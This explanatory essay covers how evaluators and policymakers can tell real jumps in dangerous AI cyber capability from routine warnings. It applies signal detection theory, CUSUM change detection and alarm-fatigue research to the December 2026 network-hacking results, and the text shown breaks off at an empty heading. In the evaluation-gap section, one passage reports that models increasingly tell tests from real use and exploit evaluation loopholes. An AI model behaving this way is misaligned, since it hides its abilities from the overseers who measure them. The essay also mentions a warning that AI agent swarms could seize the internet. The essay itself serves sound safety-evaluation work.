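# Telling real jumps in dangerous AI capability from routine warnings

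## What counts as a capability jump, and why routine warnings hide it

A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than past progress led people to expect. Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, try to detect these jumps early, and policymakers have to decide which ones call for action. Both groups constantly hear public statements about AI danger, and news of a real jump reaches them in much the same form as those statements.

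For example, on 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). On 4 December, Thesis9 replied cautiously in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the jump was big, but that the result did not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

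These statements are compatible. The Institute measured what the models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off. The NCSC told organisations to rethink their risk. Thesis9 pointed to the test conditions, in which no security team watched the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A reader of all three still has to work out what changed in December and by how much.

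### What the tests measure

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to describe models that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, such as breaking into a network. Evaluators often remove the model's safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

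The size of a jump depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a task in the top "elite" band. The same comparison can therefore be reported as a more than fourfold gain, a doubling or no change, depending on which difficulty level is quoted. The difficulty labels are also rough, since the older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

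A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them and a later jump would not change the score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All 20 had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

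### Three things people call a jump

People use "jump" for at least three different events. An invented example shows the differences. Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals, a safety plan defines a score of 60 as dangerous, and scores are normally within three points of the trend.

| What occurs | Scores of models 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Level crossing only | 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 |
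| Off-trend result only | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 46, 42, 44 |
| Change of slope only | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 41, 44, 47 |

A **level crossing** happens when a system reaches an ability that someone had named in advance as dangerous, whether or not progress was fast. In the top row, the sixth model reaches 60 with the same two-point gain as each model before it. Anyone following the trend would have expected this, but that doesn't make it less dangerous.

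An **off-trend result** is a single system's score that is well above the line fitted to earlier systems. The sixth model in the middle row scores 46, where the line through the first five predicts 40. The next two models return to that line, and all eight stay far below 60. Leaked test answers, luck, or a real advance that nobody managed to repeat could produce such a score, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

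In a **change of slope**, progress speeds up and stays faster over several systems. From the sixth model on, the bottom row climbs by three points per release instead of two. The slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier one, is therefore 1.5. No score in that row is as much as a point and a half above the line fitted to the models before it, so a check for surprising individual results would not flag any of them. But the series passes 60 with the thirteenth model, rather than the sixteenth as it would have at the old pace.

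On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability defined in its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's declaration was a level crossing, and slow progress could also have led to it because the definition doesn't mention speed.

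The AI Security Institute's result, a move from no successes to success in every completed run, is harder to classify because steady progress can also look like a sudden jump when a test has only two outcomes. If an attack needs twenty steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 12% of runs (0.9^20), while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. The Institute describes its findings as evidence of a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range. The difference between the models is certainly large, but it would take a longer series of scores to tell whether progress sped up.

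### Alarms, warnings and how to score them

An alarm is a signal produced when a measurement crosses a set line. A warning is a statement by a person or body that a danger exists or is near. The NCSC's post was a warning, although a measurement supported it. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to an alarm, but it depends a good deal on human judgement, because the line is defined in words and experts weigh several kinds of test before they say a model has crossed it.

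The distinction matters because anyone can score an alarm. On each occasion the event either occurred or did not, and the alarm either sounded or stayed silent, which gives four outcomes. Imagine that a testing body checks 200 model releases, ten of which contain a real jump:

| | Real jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 8 (hits) | 19 (false alarms) | 27 |
| Alarm stays silent | 2 (misses) | 171 (correct silences) | 173 |
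| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Four rates follow from these invented counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that set off the alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events that leave the alarm silent: 171 of 190, or 90%.
- The **base rate** is how often the event occurs among all the occasions checked: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are real: 8 of 27, or about 30%.

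Newcomers usually find the last figure too low. The test catches most jumps and rarely misfires on any one release, and still seven alarms in ten are false, because releases without a jump are so much more common. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to 20% and the test stays the same, the value rises to 67%. An alarm's record from years when the base rate was low is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it when the rate is high.

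An alarm with a low predictive value can still be useful. In this example, an alarm raises the chance that a given release contains a jump from 5% to 30%, which may well justify a second test even if it would not justify a new law. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 1%.

These calculations require agreement on which event the alarm is meant to detect. In the top row of the invented scores, an alarm set at 60 is a hit if the event is crossing a level, but a false alarm if the event is faster progress. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the alarm was right.

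### How routine warnings hide a jump

Warnings rarely come with an agreed event that would show whether they came true, as official statements on AI and hacking in 2026 illustrate. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which Britain and the United States belong, said that AI would transform cyber operations within months. The journalist Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

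Three weeks later the agency did report a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It added that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The post about a "major step change" came out the following week.

These statements concern different quantities: how many flaws vendors patch, how many attacks occur, how novel the attackers' tools are, and what the best models can do in a test. Someone who groups them all as "officials worried about AI hacking" hears the same message repeatedly, usually before any visible harm, and has some reason to stop listening by December. The late November post described criminals using cheap open models or illegally resold access, while the December post concerned frontier models with their safeguards off. Frontier models can become more capable well before ordinary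 attackers gain access to those capabilities, so a quiet September was weak evidence about what a model could do in December.

Broader warnings are even harder to check. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that AI agents working as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. The forecast has a date but also a condition, so if nothing happens by September 2027, one side can say that the safeguards worked and the other that the danger was never there. In the same week as Amodei's warning, researchers backed a former Anthropic employee's warning of human extinction and the Pentagon rejected it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

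Without a threshold to check, people tend to argue about motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists cynics' reasons for discounting companies' warnings: that talk of danger advertises a powerful product, distracts from present harms, or invites rules that only large firms can meet. He responds by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. This fairly answers the charge of insincerity. But sincere people can be wrong about timing and interested parties can be right, so arguing about motive doesn't settle whether a particular model has jumped.

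### Two errors and the evidence dilemma

Evaluators and policymakers can go wrong by ignoring a real jump because earlier warnings seemed empty, or by acting on noise.

An evaluator who misses a real jump may clear a model for release under safeguards designed for a weaker one and keep using tests that are too easy for it. A policymaker who misses one mostly loses time, which organisations need to carry out security advice. After the December result, for example, the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

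Acting on noise wastes an evaluator's testing time and makes the next alarm less credible. It also burdens users. OpenAI expected Astra's extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including network defense, and if the model had not been dangerous, that disruption would have had no benefit. A policymaker who reacts to a false signal may create a rule that does no good and is hard to remove.

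Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Over 100 independent experts helped to produce the report, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it was subject to the same delay. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Within ten months, one model had completed the Institute's simulated attack on a small company network, the Institute had built a series of harder tests, and two models had solved the hardest of those.

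More testing helps only in part, because results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Real tasks are messier than benchmarks, so benchmarks often overstate what a system can do in practice and lead to false alarms. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

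Some developers have responded by acting before they had proof. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the level 25 days later. If the further tests had indicated that the model was below that level, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on part of one project. A company can reverse such a pause almost at once, but few governments can withdraw a law as quickly, so evidence that justifies a pause may not be enough to justify a law.

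## Theory: where to set an alarm and how long detection takes

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much evidence is needed before acting. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to decide whether a noisy electronic trace contained a signal, and in 1966 the psychologists David Green and John Swets published a textbook that applied it to human perception. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* lists later uses in medical tests, airport baggage screening and the study of memory.

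### Overlapping scores and the criterion

The theory reduces the evidence from each model release to one number, such as the model's score on a hacking test. That number varies even when nothing important has changed, so releases with a capability jump and releases without one each produce a distribution of scores, and the two distributions overlap.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with eye pressure, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Better measurement can shrink the overlap, but as long as any remains, every diagnostic rule will sometimes be wrong.

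The criterion is the score at which the alarm sounds. Lowering it catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. In an example from Swets and colleagues on breast cancer screening, a radiologist who calls for more tests whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5% might catch 80% of cancers but also call for tests on 20% of healthy women. Lowering the criterion to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%.

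A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves an evaluator along the curve, while a better test has a higher curve. The area under the curve measures the test's accuracy independently of the criterion. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

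If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, a single number, *d′* ("d prime"), determines the whole ROC curve. It is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A *d′* of 2 corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.92.

People who use the same test can set very different criteria. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find cracks in them. Of the technicians, 121 used ultrasound and 133 used electrical currents. Their false alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Average accuracy also varied a lot between bases, but Swets and colleagues concluded that nobody had controlled the technicians' criteria at all. Expert panels that decide whether an AI model has reached a written danger level could differ in the same way, unless someone tells them how sure they need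 to be.

### The best criterion

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the base rate. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly staying silent, and *M* the cost of a miss, compared with correctly sounding the alarm. The derivation takes four steps:

1. After seeing the evidence, an evaluator puts the probability of a real jump at *q*. Sounding the alarm then has an average cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and staying silent has an average cost of *qM*.
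2. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as *q*/(1 − *q*) > *F*/*M*.
3. By Bayes' rule, *q*/(1 − *q*) = *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a jump than if there was none.
4. The alarm should therefore sound when *L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*).

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954. Suppose 2% of model releases contain a real jump, so (1 − *p*)/*p* is 49. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when *L* exceeds 4.9. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the criterion is 0.98. The table applies these criteria to a test with a *d′* of 2.

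| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Alarm sounds when *L* exceeds | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 17% | 0.2% | 69% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 58% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 84% | 16% | 10% |

In the bottom row the criterion is below 1, so the alarm should sound even when the evidence points very slightly against a jump. An evaluator who weighed errors this way would treat every release as a jump until a test gave some reason not to. About nine in ten of the resulting alarms would be false, even though the criterion is the best available. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that an alarm is badly set.

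The same evidence can also justify one action and not another. Suppose that missing a jump is 100 times as bad as running an unnecessary second test, but only twice as bad as passing an unnecessary law. Step 2 then justifies the second test once the chance of a real jump passes 1%, and the law only once it passes 33%. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three criteria at once when several responses of different strength are available. An alert threshold is one such criterion, set low enough to trigger closer assessment before a model reaches the level that requires new safeguards.

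An event's base rate and the harm from errors often call for opposite changes to the criterion. In Landy's example of a baggage screener, missing a bomb would be a disaster, which calls for a low criterion, but almost no bags contain one, which calls for a high criterion. Landy adds that people are bad at choosing the best criterion when the event is very rare or very common, which is a good reason to calculate it explicitly.

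### Rare jumps

Suppose again that 2% of releases are real jumps, and a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. Among 1,000 releases, the test catches 18 of the 20 jumps. It also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 releases. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. This test is nine times as likely to sound an alarm for a jump (90%) as for a release without one (10%), so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9. That is more than the 4.9 needed when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but far less than the 49 needed when the two are equally bad.

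With the same detector, rarer events mean more false alarms for each real one. Swets and colleagues describe a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for airline luggage. It would have caught 95% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. By the estimate they report, it would have produced five million false alarms for every real one in normal use. These figures imply a bomb in roughly one bag in 95 million. Yet Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity and left out the false alarm rate.

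A criterion that suits one group can be badly wrong for another. Manufacturers of early HIV tests chose their criteria for screening donated blood, then kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. About 30 per 100,000 low-risk blood donors were infected, compared with 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that if each type of error did as much harm in one group as in the other, the best criterion would be a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors and near 1 for the clinic visitors. Evaluators who tune an alarm on small model updates could need to make a similar correction before using it on major new models.

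### Many checks at once

Evaluators usually run more than one check. Suppose they run 100 independent checks on a model whose capabilities haven't jumped, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. They will get five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A single alarm from such a set is almost no evidence of a jump, and a reader who hears about it but not about the other 99 checks will badly overrate it.

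Evaluators can reduce the problem by making each check stricter. Cutting each check's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.05% brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%. But for a test with a *d′* of 2, this also lowers sensitivity from 64% to about 10%.

Counting alarms works better when a real jump would show up on many checks at once. With no jump, ten or more of the 100 checks would sound an alarm only about 3% of the time. This works only if the checks are independent. If one leaked set of answers raises the scores on 30 benchmarks, 30 alarms may be no stronger evidence than one. When errors are linked, the average number of false alarms is still five, but the false alarms come in clusters, which look much more convincing.

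### Adding up evidence over time

So far we have considered each release separately. A change in slope may never produce a single startling score, so detecting it requires combining evidence from several releases.

Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s how to do this for a choice between two hypotheses. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that Wald's sequential test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as observations arrive. It stops when the total passes an upper line, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower line, which favours the other. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution.

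Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis holds from the first observation onwards, whereas progress in AI could speed up at any time. E. S. Page dealt with a change at an unknown time in 1954, in work on industrial inspection. Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total *S*:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*), with an alarm when *S* exceeds *h*.

Here *x* is how far the latest value lies above what the earlier record predicts, in standard deviations. The allowance *k* stops small fluctuations from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot cancel out a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best *k* as half the shift the user wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation.

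Take six deviations from the expected trend, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3:

| Release | Deviation *x* | *x* − *k* | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds at the sixth release. An alarm that sounds only when a single value exceeds 2 would never have sounded, because the highest deviation is 1.8.

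For bell-shaped data and a rise of one standard deviation, *x* − 0.5 is exactly the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one value, and the running total adds up these logarithms. A total of 3.5 means that the last four deviations would be about 33 times (e^3.5) as probable if a rise began at the third release as if nothing changed. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a rise, because the method picks the starting point that fits the data best.

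Refitting the trend line after every release can hide the change the alarm is meant to detect. In the earlier invented series where progress speeds up, the last three models score 41, 44 and 47, while the old trend predicts 40, 42 and 44. Suppose the standard deviation is one point. If the evaluator keeps the trend line from the first five models, the deviations are 1, 2 and 3, the total reaches 4.5, and the alarm sounds at the eighth model. If the evaluator refits the line after every release, the line gets steeper, the deviations shrink to about 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4, and the total reaches only about 2.3, so the alarm doesn't sound.

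### The trade between false alarms and delay

Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For the one-sided CUSUM above, a standard approximation gives these averages, counted in releases:

| Alarm line *h* | Time to a false alarm | Delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

On average, the single-value alarm set at 2 detects the same rise after 6.3 releases, about as fast as the CUSUM with *h* = 3, but it sounds a false alarm every 44 releases instead of every 118. If the evaluator raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as with the CUSUM, the average delay grows to about 12 releases.

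The ranking reverses for large jumps. The statistical software maker JMP compares a CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) with an alarm on single values. Both respond to falls as well as rises, so the CUSUM gives false alarms about twice as often as in the bottom row above.

| Shift in standard deviations | Values until the single-value alarm sounds | Values until the CUSUM sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
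| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

An evaluator worried about both sudden leaps and gradual acceleration therefore has reason to run both alarms, allowing for the extra false alarms the second one adds.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked which rule gives the best trade. Lorden judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, over every possible time of change and every possible run of earlier data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain the result: as the permitted rate of false alarms falls towards zero, Page's CUSUM comes as close as any rule can to the shortest such delay. Moustakides later proved that a slightly modified version is exactly the best. When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

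ln(*T*) / *D*,

where *T* is the average time to a false alarm and *D* is the average evidence that each new observation supplies after the change, measured as a log likelihood ratio. For bell-shaped data, *D* is half the square of the shift. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 18 for a shift half that size.

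Subtle changes therefore take a long time to confirm, even with the best methods. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a data stream rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. With the alarm line at 2 on their scale, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later, which is two months for daily data or one second for a signal sampled 60 times a second. A line at 1 would have detected the rise sooner, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

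Major AI models arrive much more slowly than that. If a developer releases one every two months, a delay of 6.4 releases is more than a year. Pooling models from several developers would supply data faster, but would mix data from developers with different testing and release practices.

A policymaker may prefer to start from the longest delay they can accept. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual design by fixing that delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This suits a government that needs to learn of a change within, say, three releases and can tolerate some wasted investigations.

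### Testing twice

Evaluators can partly avoid this trade-off by testing in two stages. A quick, sensitive screen covers every release, and a slower, more specific check follows only when the screen flags one. Swets and colleagues describe a similar approach in law school admissions. Applicants with very high or very low scores on an admissions index are presumptively admitted or rejected, and the committee spends most of its time on those in between.

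This example again has 1,000 releases, with 20 real jumps. The screen has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while the check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Stage | Real jumps flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the screen | 19 | 196 | 9% |
| After a check with independent errors | 17.1 | 9.8 | 64% |
| After a check that shares half the screen's false alarms | 17.1 | 102.9 | 14% |

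If the two stages' errors are independent, the second stage raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 64%, and only 215 of the 1,000 releases need the expensive check. Using two stages misses a few more jumps than the screen alone, because both stages have to flag a jump. The check cannot recover the one jump that the screen missed.

The bottom row shows the effect of correlated errors. Suppose leaked answers cause half of the screen's false alarms, and the same leak affects the check. Those 98 releases then trigger both tests, and the share of alarms that are real rises only to 14%. A second test that merely repeats the first adds nothing. Swets and colleagues warn more generally that counting the same information twice doubles its weight and distorts the final estimate.

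A second test is therefore valuable when it is prone to different errors from the first. OpenAI's extra test of Astra on recent browser flaws guarded against contamination, but it could not remove an error common to both tests, such as a testing setup that gave the model unrealistic help. A test run by a different laboratory, with its own tasks and setup, is likely to share fewer errors with the first.

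A rare event can remain improbable even after two good tests come back positive. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for company employees, about 0.3% of whom had HIV. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive one still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

### Unknown base rates, disputed costs and events without precedent

The criterion formula needs a base rate, and nobody has a good one for AI jumps. If a record showed two jumps in 100 releases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the base rate would run from 0.24% to 7.0%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion could then be a likelihood ratio anywhere from about 42 down to 1.3. On a test with a *d′* of 2, those two criteria would give sensitivities of 19% and 81%. The base rate may also have changed since the record was collected.

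Evaluators can avoid some of this by reporting how strong the evidence is and leaving the base rate to the reader. The statement "this result is nine times as likely if the model has jumped as if it hasn't" is useful whether readers think jumps are common or rare. A verdict that combines the evidence with an unstated base rate is much less useful.

Change detection in Lorden's form needs no base rate, because the user specifies only how often false alarms may occur. It does assume that the distribution of the data is known before and after the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) criticises assuming one exact distribution for each period as far too simple. AI scores fit this assumption poorly because benchmarks change and successive models share training methods and test flaws. If one flaw raises several scores in a row, CUSUM adds them up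 as though each were independent evidence.

Costs pose a different problem, because people who have the same facts can still disagree about them. Swets and colleagues describe a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres. A quarter would raise the subject of reduced life expectancy with patients whose chance of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. We can use the formula in reverse to find the relative costs these answers imply. A 15% threshold implies that staying silent with an infected patient is nearly six times as bad as alarming an uninfected one, while a 95% threshold implies that the false alarm is 19 times as bad as the silence.

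The same calculation works for any AI threshold that someone can express as a probability. Swets and colleagues argue that every threshold implies a judgment about how bad false alarms are compared with missed dangers, and that stating that judgment openly invites criticism that can improve it. This is persuasive, although it won't produce agreement between a company harmed by a delay and members of the public harmed by an accident. False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, if people respond less to each later alarm.

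An alarm is hardest to set for an event that has never happened, such as an AI system disabling a country's power grid on its own. A base rate of zero in the formula makes the criterion infinite, so the alarm never sounds. But the true rate may be above zero even if the event has never happened. If 3% of releases led to such an event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 releases.

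Evaluators can measure the false alarm rate even for an unprecedented event, by running the alarm on systems that everyone agrees are harmless. They can then set a tolerable rate and choose the most sensitive test that meets it, as Swets and colleagues suggest for cases where someone can state the highest acceptable false alarm rate. Sensitivity is harder to measure because there are no real cases to detect. Evaluators have to estimate it from substitutes, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the substitutes resemble real cases. The AI Security Institute's simulated company network is one such substitute. Thesis9 pointed out that it had no security team watching it, which directly affects how well the result applies to a real company.

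## Laboratory experiments on alarms that are often wrong

The criterion formula shows when an alarm should sound, but it assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1980s by giving volunteers unreliable alarms and recording what they do. Because the experimenters control how often the alarm is wrong, they can show that false alarms change behaviour, which is much harder to do on a hospital ward or in a government office.

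### Cancelled threats

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the experiments that make up *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants expected an electric shock, the experimenters cancelled it, and a new threat followed. Breznitz found the effect in both fear and protective behaviour, meaning action that participants took before the shock was due.

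In these experiments, three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock over about three minutes. Participants could protect themselves at any point, but most who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. Few people who ignored the first warning acted on a later one.

Fear is a less direct sign of belief than protective action. Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid, and gave half of them a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task, that half had lower heart rates than the people who only waited. The shock was equally certain for both groups, so a person can become calmer without doubting the warning.

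### Probability matching

Later experimenters used many alarms instead of one or two frightening ones. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none. More urgent alarms changed the response rate only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, brought the result to a wider audience.

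Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it costs more than a consistent rule. Suppose that a share *v* of alarms is real, that a person answers a share *r* of them, and that nothing distinguishes the real ones from the false ones. With *F* and *M* again as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the average cost per alarm is

*r*(1 − *v*)*F* + (1 − *r*)*vM*.

This is a straight line in *r*, so the cheapest choice is at one end: every alarm if *vM* is greater than (1 − *v*)*F*, as in the earlier rule, and none if it is smaller. When a quarter of alarms are real, the average costs, in units of one false alarm, are:

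| Policy | A miss is as bad as a false alarm | A miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Answer none | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Answer a quarter (matching) | 0.38 | 2.06 |

If missing a real event is ten times as bad as answering a false alarm, matching does nearly three times as much harm as answering every alarm, because it misses three quarters of the real events. An office that investigates a quarter of its alarms therefore needs some evidence for choosing which ones.

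People make the same mistake outside alarm tasks. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward. Research suggests this tendency is instinctive.

But matching is less common than Bliss's figure suggests. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies, and decided whether to rework each container that a red light marked as faulty. The students were in five groups, each with a different share of real alarms: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They had no other information about the containers, and lost two points whenever they reworked a good container or failed to rework a faulty one.

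By the second half of the experiment, the group with the least reliable alarm answered about 16% of alarms, while the groups with the two most reliable alarms answered almost all of them. On average, the less reliable groups seemed to match their response rate to how often the alarm was right, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

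Bliss's later review of such experiments may explain part of the difference. Manzey and colleagues report that it found all-or-none responses were rare (0% to 12%) when people could check an alarm against other information, and rose to as much as 52% when they could not. Others have still repeated matching as a fixed rule. Meng'anyi, Omondi and Muiva (2017) write in *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* that carers answer about 90% of alarms they believe to be 90% reliable and about 10% of those they believe to be 10% reliable. Yet 78 of the 87 nurses they surveyed said they never ignored alarms. Nurses may not act as they report, but the student experiments are a weak basis for a fixed rule about professionals.

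The students who ignored nearly every alarm acted reasonably, because both errors carried the same penalty and ignoring an alarm that is usually false earns the most points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of them would have ignored the same alarm if the penalty for a miss had been ten times as large. It also lasted only about 26 minutes after practice, with a bonus of at most €8. An evaluator may wait months between alarms and have a career at stake, which could make them more or less likely to ignore an alarm.

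People can also respond more slowly to unreliable alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings of different reliability. Responses were mostly immediate when at least 39% of warnings were true, but much slower when only 25% were. In the earlier example where 2% of releases contained a jump and a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion also produced alarms that were right 25% of the time. If people respond slowly to such alarms, that criterion may not be the best in practice.

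### Compliance and reliance

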